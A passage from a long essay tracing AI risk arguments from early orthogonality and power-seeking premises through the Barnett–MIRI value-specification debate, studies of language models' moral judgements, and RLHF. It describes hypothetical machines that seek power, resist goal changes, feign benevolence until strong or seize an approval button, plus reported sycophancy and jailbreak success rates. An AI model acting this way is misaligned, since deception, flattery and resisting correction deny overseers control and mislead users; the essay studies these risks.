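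Most of the 2012 text supports "possible". Bostrom wrote "in principle", described the points on his graph as logically possible agents, and added in a footnote that the thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. The main phrase supporting the other reading is "freely vary". He also wrote that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike ones, which is a reason to think bad goals likely but is separate from the thesis.

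His 2014 book *Superintelligence* words the thesis slightly differently. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), the formal statement keeps "could in principle" but drops the axes and "freely vary". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) quotes a nearby sentence about "the independence of intelligence and motivation", where Bostrom had earlier written only "the main idea". He also stopped describing the exceptions to the thesis as "weak". "Possible" is still the better reading of both texts, because Bostrom argued only for possibility, but a reader who began with the book could understandably think he meant statistical independence.

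It is unclear how many people read the thesis the other way. In a 2026 forum argument about it, one participant cited a poll in which 14 of 16 people took it to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. The poll comes from *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post from about 2022. Its writer also ran a second poll with different wording, in which 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility, but the 2026 participant did not mention that result.

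Neither poll is strong evidence. Some respondents to the first may have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither thing logically implies the other, which is close to the "possible" reading. Early in the second, a commenter called the absence of any statistical relationship "clearly false", which probably put others off that answer. The respondents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 16 would leave the true share anywhere between about 64% and 97%. The post's writer guessed that 20% to 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to mean independence. The post also quotes firmer evidence that the misreading exists, a published paper in which David Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that a machine's goals are "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom for it.

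The *Orthogonality Thesis* page on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, also includes a claim in between. This stricter version of the thesis holds that a machine with a strange goal is no harder to build than the goal itself is to pursue. If engineers found it unusually difficult to make a machine keep pursuing any goal except kindness, the stricter version would be wrong, although an unkind superintelligence might still be possible.

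Some objections depend on the same distinction. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued that anyone who accepts the "practical version" must stop believing that education makes people morally better. That is a fair objection to the claim that goals are independent of intelligence, but Bostrom's thesis is compatible with education improving nearly everyone. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, conceded that it is false "taken literally", because of goals such as wanting to be an idiot. Such exceptions hardly matter in practice, because machines with those goals are not the ones people fear.

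*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports a small real example from OpenAI. While a language model was being trained on people's ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write almost nothing else, though its English stayed fluent. The same method had produced the same skill, directed at the opposite goal. The model was far too weak to be evidence about a superintelligence, but the case makes it harder to believe that skill alone brings good aims.

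On the "possible" reading, the thesis mainly rules out the idea that a machine will be good simply because it is intelligent. Yudkowsky believed this idea as a teenager, and some people still do. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell found it hard to believe that a superintelligent system would not care about human values.

### The early argument in five premises

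1. Intelligence does not fix goals.
2. Human values are complex and hard to specify.
3. A goal learned from examples will diverge from the intended one in new conditions.
4. A strong agent with a wrong goal will seek power.
5. Capability may rise suddenly, leaving one chance to get the goal right.

The conclusion is that the first superintelligence will probably be a disaster unless somebody has worked out beforehand how to give it a good goal. Each of the five premises has an early source, but the arrangement is a rational reconstruction, since no writer of 2001 to 2008 set them out in this order. Yudkowsky and colleagues came closest in 2010, with passages for every premise except the third. The PDF now in circulation is a later edition of that 2010 text, since it carries the institute's later name and lists a web page accessed in May 2012.

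Yudkowsky stated the first premise in his paperclip message of March 2003, and Bostrom stated it in his paperclip paper of the same year. Hibbard agreed with them. He wanted regulations requiring designers to build in love for humans, which he would not have wanted if he had expected intelligence to bring it.

In the second premise, "specify" has at least three senses, and the early writers disagreed about only some of them. It can mean writing values down as rules, conveying them through examples, or getting a machine to adopt them as its goal. Hibbard thought that written rules would fail, and gave this as a reason for his 2001 plan. He trusted examples to convey values, but Yudkowsky did not. Muehlhauser raised the problem of adoption in 2012, when he told Hibbard that a machine able to learn our values might have no motive to act on them.

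The 2006 quarrel centred on the third premise. Yudkowsky stated it most fully in *Magical Categories*, and his email of 12 June 2006 contains an earlier version. His examples support only the wording "may diverge", which fits the "danger" he wrote of in that email. Hibbard rejected the premise for any sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people. The most similar passage in the 2010 paper is about a different problem. There, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe machine "might actively mimic safe benevolence" until it was powerful. In both cases the builders would see good behaviour followed by bad, but this machine would be hiding a goal it already had, whereas the smiley-face machine had learned the wrong goal.

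Omohundro's 2008 paper is the main early source for the power-seeking argument. Yudkowsky and colleagues described the danger in terms of resources, since people need energy and materials to live and a machine might use these for something else. Bostrom later turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine that has a goal for the future has a reason to keep existing until it achieves that goal, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people changing its goal. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drives" because an agent can pursue an intermediate aim without feeling a drive to, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

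Omohundro and Bostrom both qualified their claims. Omohundro described tendencies that would appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom listed cases in which an agent might change its own goals, for example to convince others that it would keep a promise. So the premise should be "will probably seek power unless its designers prevent it", not "will seek power". Hibbard had warned in 2001 against giving machines values in their own interests, but leaving such values out would not prevent the behaviour Omohundro described, because almost any other goal leads to it. By 2012 Hibbard accepted that a very powerful machine with a badly specified goal would be dangerous.

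The idea of a sudden rise in capability goes back to Good. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that better AI would speed up AI research, but that progress would also get harder as the easiest improvements were used up. They thought the rise would probably be fast. If the missing ingredient was software, there might be a lot of spare hardware by the time somebody found it, and the owner could immediately run many copies of the AI at high speed. They wrote that a machine as good at AI research as people "might" become superintelligent before anyone could develop adequate safety measures. Hanson was the main early opponent of the premise that the rise would be sudden. Hibbard seems to have expected safety to keep pace, since he assumed in 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence would also have superhuman recognition of human emotions.

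The argument depends on some premises more than others. The second and third describe different ways a machine could end up with a wrong goal, and the argument needs only one of them. Even if values were easy to specify, the conclusion could still follow if training gave machines other goals. Without the premise about power-seeking, a machine with a wrong goal is usually just a faulty product. If capability rises slowly, builders may have time to notice and fix their mistakes.

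### What later writers changed

Four later texts are the usual sources for the current version of the argument. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, posted *AGI Safety from First Principles* in 2020. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finished a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in 2021. Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* in 2022. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

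Orthogonality matters less in most of these arguments. Carlsmith does not list it among his premises. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann ask what goals training is likely to produce, and showing that a bad goal is possible does not settle that question. Yudkowsky and Soares still argue for orthogonality at some length, because they are writing for a public that may expect an intelligent machine to be kind.

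The problem of specifying values has become narrower. Ngo and his co-authors worry that engineers will reward the wrong behaviour, for instance because the people who rate a model's answers can be misled. This is a problem with scoring what a system does, and it could arise even if the system understood human values perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that engineers have no reliable way to give a machine any chosen goal, however well they describe that goal.

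The premise about learned goals changes most. In the 2006 version, a separate recogniser misclassifies tiny smiley faces. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann are concerned with goals that form inside the trained system. On their account, a system could receive a perfectly accurate reward throughout training and still learn to pursue something that was only correlated with that reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by saying that modern AIs are grown rather than designed. Engineers design the training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to read goals from those numbers. They compare this with evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to find energy-rich food and so gave them a taste for sweetness. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories.

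In 2010, Yudkowsky was much more hopeful about inspecting machines. He and his colleagues pointed out that someone could look inside Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and see that it was searching for winning positions. They thought it might be possible to give "strong guarantees about an agent's motivations" because computer chips are so predictable. That hope made sense for a program people had written line by line, but the change to "grown" machines removed the kind of solution he had been working towards.

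All four texts keep power-seeking, with conditions that the early writers mostly left in the background. Ngo argues that a machine must be an agent with large-scale goals before the argument applies, and treats it as an open question whether training will produce one. Carlsmith restricts his argument to systems with advanced skills that make plans and understand how power would help them. He also adds a premise about incentives, and gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

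| Carlsmith's premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
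| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The table lets a reader see where she disagrees with him and how much that changes the total. If she thinks the chance that safe systems are much harder to build is 10% instead of 40%, her total falls to about 1.3%. The early texts have no such table, and it is often impossible to tell how confident their authors were in a given step.

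Most versions no longer depend on a sudden rise. Ngo treats the speed of progress as one factor among several, including how well people can understand the machines and whether governments and companies can coordinate. No step in Carlsmith's table requires a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares still claim there is one chance, but they give a different reason. Engineers can test a machine only while it is too weak to take over, and the machine that matters is one strong enough to do so. That difference would exist even if progress were slow.

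Not everyone has adopted the new version. When Swoboda and colleagues summarised the case for extinction risk in 2025, they began with the difficulty of stating what we want, illustrated by King Midas, and went on to instrumental goals, an intelligence explosion and a machine that resists correction. They left out goals that arise in training, so a critic who answered their summary would be answering something close to the argument of 2010.

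### Whether the arguments had shifted

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (May 2019), Adamczewski claimed that people who worked on AI risk had changed their arguments. He took Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the classic statement of the earlier argument. According to Adamczewski, Bostrom had to assume a sudden jump in capability to argue that one machine could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough of a lead to take control of the world) and that people could not solve the problem by trial and error. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had since dropped that assumption but still worried about misaligned goals. Others had turned to misuse, or to the risk that AI would make war between great powers more likely, neither of which depends on a machine having the wrong goal.

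Ngo had noticed the same variety that January after a conference on beneficial AI. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six distinct arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, criticised the classic AI risk arguments in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, July 2020). He doubted the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single powerful system suddenly appears in a world otherwise much like today's. If progress is smoother, people will meet weaker versions of the problem first and can learn from them.

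Garfinkel also thought the classic writers separated the work of making a machine capable from the work of giving it a goal. In practice, engineers do much of both at the same time. A household robot that throws out the furniture to clean the floor is not yet good at cleaning, and its makers would have to fix that before they could sell it.

Garfinkel's third criticism was that writers moved too quickly from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the goals we build will be dangerous". Suppose a lift has ten bolts, each either tight or loose. Of the 1,024 possible arrangements, 1,023 have at least one loose bolt, but that is no reason to expect one, because a fitter tightens them. It is the same mistake to read the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which goals are likely. The mistake can also be made with instrumental convergence, since Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" is a range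 of possible goals too. Garfinkel did not conclude that AI was safe, and he still thought the work was worthwhile, but he wanted better arguments for it.

The replies to Adamczewski were brief. One commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* objected that arms races, supposedly one of the newer worries, also depend on sudden growth, since countries race only if they expect the winner to gain a large lead. That is partly right, but countries only have to expect such a lead, so they could race even if the sudden growth never came. Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy, thought that some of Adamczewski's open questions had fairly obvious answers and wondered whether anyone had suggested them to him.

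In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo considered three explanations for the change. One was that readers had misinterpreted the early writers, or that those writers had stressed some of their beliefs over others, so that only the emphasis had shifted. He thought the other two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. He did not expect any one of the three to explain most of the change.

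The early texts partly support the idea that the emphasis changed. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended research on how to avoid an AI arms race, which they feared might be won by the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety. Hibbard had worried for years about rich and powerful people using intelligent machines against everyone else. Both concerns predate 2019, but they had not been central to the argument most readers knew.

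But not every difference is one of emphasis. A goal that forms inside a trained network is a different problem from a recogniser that misclassifies pictures, and the reasons given for "one chance" in 2025 differ from those given in 2010. These changes don't show that the early writers were wrong. The newer premise about learned goals is also a good answer to Garfinkel's point about the household robot. The robot's makers will correct the faults that appear in their tests, but a goal that fits every test may still make the robot behave badly in conditions they never tried.

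### Four verdicts

A reader who compares an early premise with what engineers have learned since can reach one of four verdicts:

- *Supported*: systems that people have built since then give us good reason to be more confident in the premise, in the sense its author meant.
- *Refuted*: those systems give us good reason to think that the premise is false in that sense.
- *Replaced by another premise*: people who defend the conclusion now rely on a different claim to do the same job. The verdict should name the new claim and someone who makes it.
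- *Untouched*: nothing that anyone has built gives us much reason to change our minds, perhaps because the premise is about what is logically possible or about machines far stronger than today's.

A premise with two senses may need a separate verdict for each. For example, values could turn out to be easy to convey by examples but hard to make a machine adopt. A bad illustration also doesn't refute a premise. If every image classifier could recognise a molecular smiley face, Yudkowsky would need a new example, but training data might still fail to settle other cases.

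"Replaced" is the easiest verdict to misuse. Defenders of an argument can use it to avoid admitting that a premise failed, and critics can use it to suggest that the defenders keep changing their argument. A premise may still be true after people stop relying on it, so the reader should also ask whether it had been supported or refuted by then.

Deep learning has not changed the first premise in Bostrom's sense, that a superintelligence with almost any goal is possible. Ziegler's accident mildly supports the same claim about much weaker systems. If the premise instead means that bad goals are likely, it was never a separate premise, because its truth depends on what values engineers can specify and what goals their training methods produce.

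## Did language models show that human values are easier to specify?

The early argument included the premise that human values are complex and hard to specify. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, started a long dispute about that premise with a LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, all of MIRI, had expected it to be hard to give a computer a usable account of what people value. He thought GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that March, showed that this was easier than they had expected. All three disagreed, partly about GPT-4 and partly about what they had claimed.

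Three claims were easy to confuse in this dispute:

- *Understanding*: a superintelligent machine will not understand what people value.
- *Specification*: people cannot write down their values, or extract them from data, in a form that a machine could use as its goal.
- *Motivation*: a machine will not care about human values, even if it understands them.

Barnett wrote several times that he did not attribute the claim about understanding to MIRI, and he agreed that its staff had always expected trouble with motivation. He was writing about specification, which they had called "value identification" or "value specification". In his sense, solving that problem means having a function that takes an outcome and returns a number for how good it is, about as accurately as an ordinary person could judge it. The function should score "she escaped the fire unhurt" above "she escaped with terrible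 burns". Having such a function requires more than a machine that understands people's values, because that machine might lie about them or stay silent.

GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant rather than what they literally wrote. Barnett expected later models, which would also process images and other media, to be good enough to serve as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone had completely solved specification.

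### The passages from 2016 and 2017

In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a fable to explain why people should expect alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) to be hard. Programmers build a machine to produce smiles. At first, it can do this only by making people happy. As it gets smarter, it suggests injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. It predicts that the programmers would object and change its goal, so it behaves reassuringly in the meantime.

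Barnett took the fable as evidence that Yudkowsky saw badly specified goals as a main reason for the difficulty. Bensinger replied that the machine in it talks to its programmers in English and can predict what they want. So the fable rules out the claim about understanding, but it fits the other two, because the programmers keep leaving things out of the goal and the machine protects that goal although it knows they meant something else.

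Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger thought Barnett had missed the context. Soares was imagining an engineer who opens a machine, finds the part that represents a person's preferences and connects it to the machine's goal. In a simpler example from the same paper, programmers want a machine to make diamonds, so they mark the carbon atoms in its model of the world. If the machine later learns physics and replaces the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons, the marks no longer refer to anything.

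Bensinger was right about the context, and the paper's abstract also warns that a machine might understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. But extraction is still a hard step on Bensinger's reading, so the passage doesn't refute Barnett.

A talk Soares gave in 2017 supports Barnett more. He used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then described the critical work as "mostly in designing an effective value learning process", along with making sure that the machine's search for the best action used the resulting objective. By 2023 Soares was writing that he had "long said" that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. "Value learning"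 is vague enough to cover some of the work of pointing a mind at a goal, but the talk shows that in 2017 he treated getting the right objective as a major part of the problem.

Bensinger, who had worked on these materials, said that the cauldron example was a theoretical puzzle, not a forecast of when robots would carry water. Nobody could write a simple formal description of a powerful system that would fill a cauldron and then stop, without dangerous side effects, and MIRI had hoped that a mathematician would find this annoying enough to solve. He also said that Soares had limited his claims to systems that were good at modelling their surroundings. This is a believable account of what they intended. It also explains why Barnett and MIRI disagreed about the same evidence, since a chatbot can follow an everyday instruction sensibly even though nobody has written that formal description.

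The clearest evidence for Barnett's view is an Arbital page about machines that defer to people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that MIRI was responding to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favoured machines that try to satisfy human preferences. MIRI worried that such a machine might still get those preferences badly wrong, for instance by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The page's author, presumably Yudkowsky, wrote that ideally researchers would have a function that takes a full physical description of the universe and returns its true value. Such a function would "probably" solve the whole problem, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had failed immediately.

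This passage shows that MIRI considered such a function important and missing in 2017, but not whether GPT-4 comes close to being one. GPT-4 is given a few sentences in which someone has already identified the people involved and described what happened. The function on the Arbital page would start from particles and have to work out which of them made up a person. Barnett argued that the function need only be as good as an ordinary human judge, because Yudkowsky had written that he would settle for a machine that does not kill everyone. That is a fair answer about accuracy, but it doesn't address the difference in inputs.

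### The parable of 2007 and the note of 2024

In Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a man tries to save his elderly mother from a burning building with an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. He asks for her to be far from the centre of the building, and the building explodes and hurls her body through the air. Yudkowsky points out that the man also wanted her alive and unhurt, and would have kept finding further conditions for a very long time.

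Some readers treated the parable as a failed prediction that machines would lack common sense. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note calling this a misrepresentation. He wrote that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" but about how much information it takes to describe human values, which matters because a superintelligence would have to want something that complex.

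The text supports him against those readers, since the pump has no mind and so cannot misunderstand anybody. But Barnett had cited the parable for the difficulty of stating a wish, and *Magical Categories*, which Yudkowsky wrote the year after the parable, supports that use. In a discussion of an AI's goals, he wrote that people underestimate how hard it is to teach a concept from examples. He added that they also underestimate "the difficulty of describing the concept directly", and referred readers to the parable. An Arbital page on the complexity of value makes the same connection, explaining that a nice AI is hard to build because niceness "requires a lot of work to specify".

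A reader who reviewed Barnett's post thought that someone who had recently read the old essays would know what they said better than someone who remembered them from 2008. That is reasonable for the wording, but Yudkowsky is still the best source on what he meant.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

People often cite the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay as a summary of the claim about motivation, that the machine knows what you asked for and ignores it. As Barnett pointed out, the essay contains a different argument. In it, programmers write a goal into an early version of a machine before they fully understand human values. When the machine becomes superintelligent, it sees what they should have written but keeps pursuing what they did write. They cannot fix this by telling it to become friendly later, because they would have to write "friendly" in code too.

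The genie therefore pursues the goal it received, regardless of what its makers intended. Understanding their intentions would not fix this specification problem. Bensinger mostly accepted the correction, adding that he had written the essay before he joined MIRI, soon after he first learned about the subject. Parts of it now seemed confused to him, particularly its apparent assumption that programmers could write out a goal by hand. The essay is therefore good evidence of how people argued in 2013 but weak evidence of MIRI's official position.

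### What "Magical Categories" decides

Yudkowsky wrote in this post that the real problem of Friendly AI was communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". Just before that, he sarcastically described a plan to train a neural network classifier on a few good and bad things, then connect it to a machine that maximises whatever the classifier approves of. He called this a fallacy. Barnett's proposal was close to a modern version of the plan, with a language model as the classifier. The passage therefore shows that in 2008 Yudkowsky thought that specification was hard and that examples alone would not solve it.

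Yudkowsky also wrote that a solution had to go beyond learning from "human-labeled training data". Language models only partly contradict this, because they learn most of what they know about morality by predicting enormous amounts of text that nobody labelled as good or bad. Human ratings come afterwards. The text includes novels, court judgments and advice columns in which people argue about hard cases, which is much richer material than the few pictures of smiles and boats that Yudkowsky's classifier had to learn from.

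Barnett could accept the example at the end of the post, although it seems to favour MIRI's side. In it, the machine has a perfect concept of a smile and still mass-produces smiling faces. A smile is a poor substitute for everything people value, so this machine also has a badly specified goal. The example shows only that an accurate concept of the wrong thing doesn't help, because the machine was never given the right values to ignore.

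### The replies of 2023 and 2024

Yudkowsky answered Barnett in the comments that October. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that it was straightforward in theory to get a machine to predict something, but not to get the machine to prefer it. He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Even if the finished machine would need them, they do not help with the main obstacle to building it.

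Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was arguing with a "stock character", since Barnett's post had already denied that MIRI expected machines to fail to understand people. Barnett was right about that. Yudkowsky was also right about his own past, because even as a teenager he had expected a superintelligence to work out for itself what was good.

Another commenter under Barnett's post clarified the disagreement in a two-line summary, which Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. The commenter took Yudkowsky to be saying that human values are a small target that nobody will hit by luck, and Barnett to be saying that the target had become easy to describe, because a program could call GPT and ask what is good.

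A small calculation shows what each of them had in mind. Suppose a goal depends on 20 yes-or-no choices and nobody can influence how training settles them. The chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If a ready-made function leaves only five of those choices, the chance improves to 1 in 32. The builders are still relying on luck if nobody can influence those five, but if they can control all of them, the function has saved a great deal of work.

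One objector noted that a program can also contain a short instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Nobody thinks that would solve alignment. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger on the telephone would be slow and would know nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system making it. The defender is right that a language model would be more convenient, but this leaves open whether the system would act on the model's answers.

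In October 2024 Yudkowsky and Barnett argued again, below the parable. Yudkowsky conceded that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches, but denied that anyone could simply connect it to an AI, because the evaluator has to exist physically. If a person presses a button to show approval, for example, an AI with the goal of getting the button pressed could drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and people could use other AI tools to help them check. He also called the parable an example of "outer alignment", a later term for making designers' stated objective match what they want. Yudkowsky objected that nobody used the term in 2007, and Barnett replied that he meant it only as a description.

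Another participant in that thread noticed a difficulty for MIRI's argument. If nobody can influence a machine's goals, it will probably end up with the wrong ones even if human values are simple, so the complexity of those values makes little difference. Complexity matters most when designers have limited control and might manage to instil a simple goal but not a complicated one.

Bensinger gave a reason to expect knowledge and goals to develop differently. He wrote in the comments under Barnett's post that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because errors in one field tend to cause errors in others. But a machine that does not value human welfare can still predict the economy well. A critic answered that training corrects whatever its designers choose to penalise, including bad behaviour. Both points are sound, but the critic's depends on whether the people scoring the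 behaviour can tell a good goal from one that only looks good, which is a question about training rather than values.

In the same thread, a commenter who shared much of MIRI's view described an imaginary predictor that simulates all of physics. It would answer moral questions just as a person would, but nothing inside it would correspond to "human values", so engineers could not make that concept its goal. Good answers therefore do not guarantee a usable concept inside the machine. But this predictor would need an impossibly large computer, whereas a real network has to find shortcuts, which may include concepts like ours. The commenter acknowledged that evidence from inside real networks would help to settle whether they contain such concepts.

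Yudkowsky did change his estimate of the chances of alignment success because of modern AI, mostly for the worse. He wrote that deep learning was a "huge update against alignment success" because nobody can see what the networks are doing. He considered the central role of language models a small update in favour, since people might be able to make a system reason in readable English.

Perhaps more importantly, Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a reader's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only "modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suggested that this explains much of the early pessimism. If machines come to understand people years before they become superintelligent, rather than just before, people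 can use that understanding while the machines are still weak.

Barnett was right that MIRI's writers considered specification hard and thought it mattered. Bensinger said that by 2014 they used "value specification" for a "smallish but nontrivial part" of the problem. The record doesn't show that they thought it was the main part, and the texts from 2016 and 2017 repeatedly warn that knowing what people want is not enough. A year after his post, Barnett still stood by its content, but said he had written it carelessly and should not have tied his point to MIRI's framing. In his simpler version, people around 2015 feared machines that would follow a flawed goal to the letter, and language models don't usually behave that way.

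### How well models judge moral cases

Whatever MIRI believed, in tests language models often judge familiar moral cases about as well as people do. For *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. They asked GPT-4o for advice on each, then had Americans compare it with the published column. The Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

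This result would have astonished people in 2008. But it measures readers' impressions of the advice, and they may rate an answer highly because it is fluent and agreeable rather than because the advice is good. The dilemmas also came from ordinary life, and a model's training data includes thousands of similar cases.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found less reassuring results in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, the models were more inclined than the people to do nothing.

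In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". If one person asks whether to report a colleague, and another asks whether to keep quiet about the same colleague, a model with this bias may answer "no" to both and so recommend opposite actions. People did not show the same bias. The researchers traced it to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so engineers might be able to remove it. But a function for scoring outcomes should not change its score because someone rephrased the question.

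Models also often side with whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT*, a study of flattery in language models (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 models on moral conflicts between two people, presenting each conflict from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told whichever person was asking that he or she was in the right. Such a model may be able to predict how most people would judge the conflict, but its answer to the user is still a poor measure of who behaved better.

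Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, and newer ones may do better on the same questions. None of the studies covers cases that are truly new. The best early example is still Yudkowsky's example of life support, which raised questions that nobody in ancient Greece had to answer. A model trained on today's arguments will have learned the considerations they contain. If a future technology raises others, people may not agree on the right answer, and researchers would then have no standard for grading the model.

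### When someone searches for mistakes

A judge that is right about ordinary cases can still be unsafe as a goal, because a machine that maximises the judge's score will search for unusual cases. Suppose a model acting as the judge scores 9,999 of every 10,000 plans correctly but gives a superb score to the remaining one, which is harmful. Someone who asks it about ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a mistake, but a machine that searches a million plans will find about 100. If those harmful plans score higher than all the good ones, the machine will choose one of them.

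The nearest large experiment concerns attempts to talk models into giving dangerous help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) tried 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get a version of Claude to break its rules. Without extra protection, 86% worked. The researchers then added separate filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and the success rate fell to 4.4%. In a public challenge that February, four of 339 participants still got past all eight levels.

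These results support both sides to some extent. The researchers turned a list written in plain English into a working safeguard, a kind of specification that the early writers did not expect to be so easy. But the model's own judgement often failed against prompts designed to exploit its weaknesses. One person who disagreed with Barnett in 2023 wrote under his post that they would change their mind if models could resist such prompts without extra filters. The 2025 results did not meet that test. They are also only indirect evidence about a machine that maximises a moral score, because they concern refusals of dangerous requests rather than judgements about what makes a good world.

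A judge can also mislead a machine without making any obvious error. People rate a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it. A hospital with a full medicine cupboard sounds better than one with an empty cupboard, because the medicine will cure patients. A machine whose goal is a high rating may keep filling cupboards and never treat anyone. To avoid this, the judge would have to separate what is good in itself from what is useful for getting it, which ordinary ratings don't do.

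The premise that values are hard to specify therefore has to be judged as three separate claims. Nobody has written human values down as rules, and engineers made progress by giving up the attempt, which supports Hibbard as well as Yudkowsky. Machines have learned from human data to judge everyday moral cases about as well as people do, at least when the cases are described in words, which refutes the claim that they couldn't. The claim that nobody has a function a superintelligence could safely maximise remains untested, because nobody has built a superintelligence or tested anything close to one.

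That last claim may matter less than the early writers assumed. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mainly on a machine reliably rejecting "options for rogue behavior". The machine would not have to want the same long-term future as people, and the concepts behind its refusals need not be especially human as long as they work on the dangerous opportunities it actually meets. Those opportunities are a smaller set than every possible future. A machine that only has to avoid certain actions also has less reason to search for outcomes that fool a judge.

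Yudkowsky, too, would rather give an early superintelligence a limited goal than a complete account of human values. In the comments under Barnett's post, he suggested "low impact" and "corrigibility", which means roughly that a machine lets people correct it. He thought language models would help little with these goals, because people do not have such values themselves and so do not display them in their writing. Another commenter replied that people write about obeying instructions and avoiding side effects all the time. A model can probably learn what corrigibility means from such text, but that does not make the model corrigible.

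## Do trained systems acquire the goals their designers intended?

Companies now train chatbots with RLHF, which broadly resembles the plan Hibbard published in 2001. Both train one system to assess people's reactions, then use its assessments to reward another system. In 2006, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about whether a goal learned from examples would diverge from the intended one in new conditions, but they had no such system to examine. Researchers have since built many and deliberately made some of them fail.

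### How RLHF works

Engineers usually begin by training the language model on good answers that people have written. They then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Given a question and an answer, the reward model returns a single number as a score. The engineers use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, and they penalize it for drifting away from the model they started with.

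People only compare answers, so nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. Engineers get round this by assuming that the further an answer's score is ahead, the more likely a person is to pick it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the standard form of this assumption. Leaving out a setting for how erratic people's choices are, and writing r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B, it is:

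P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The training procedure then tries to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(the answer the person picked)

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, in which case the procedure adjusts the network's weights to narrow or reverse the gap. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing because only the gap matters, so the reward model learns which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good.

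The deduction for drifting also has a simple form:

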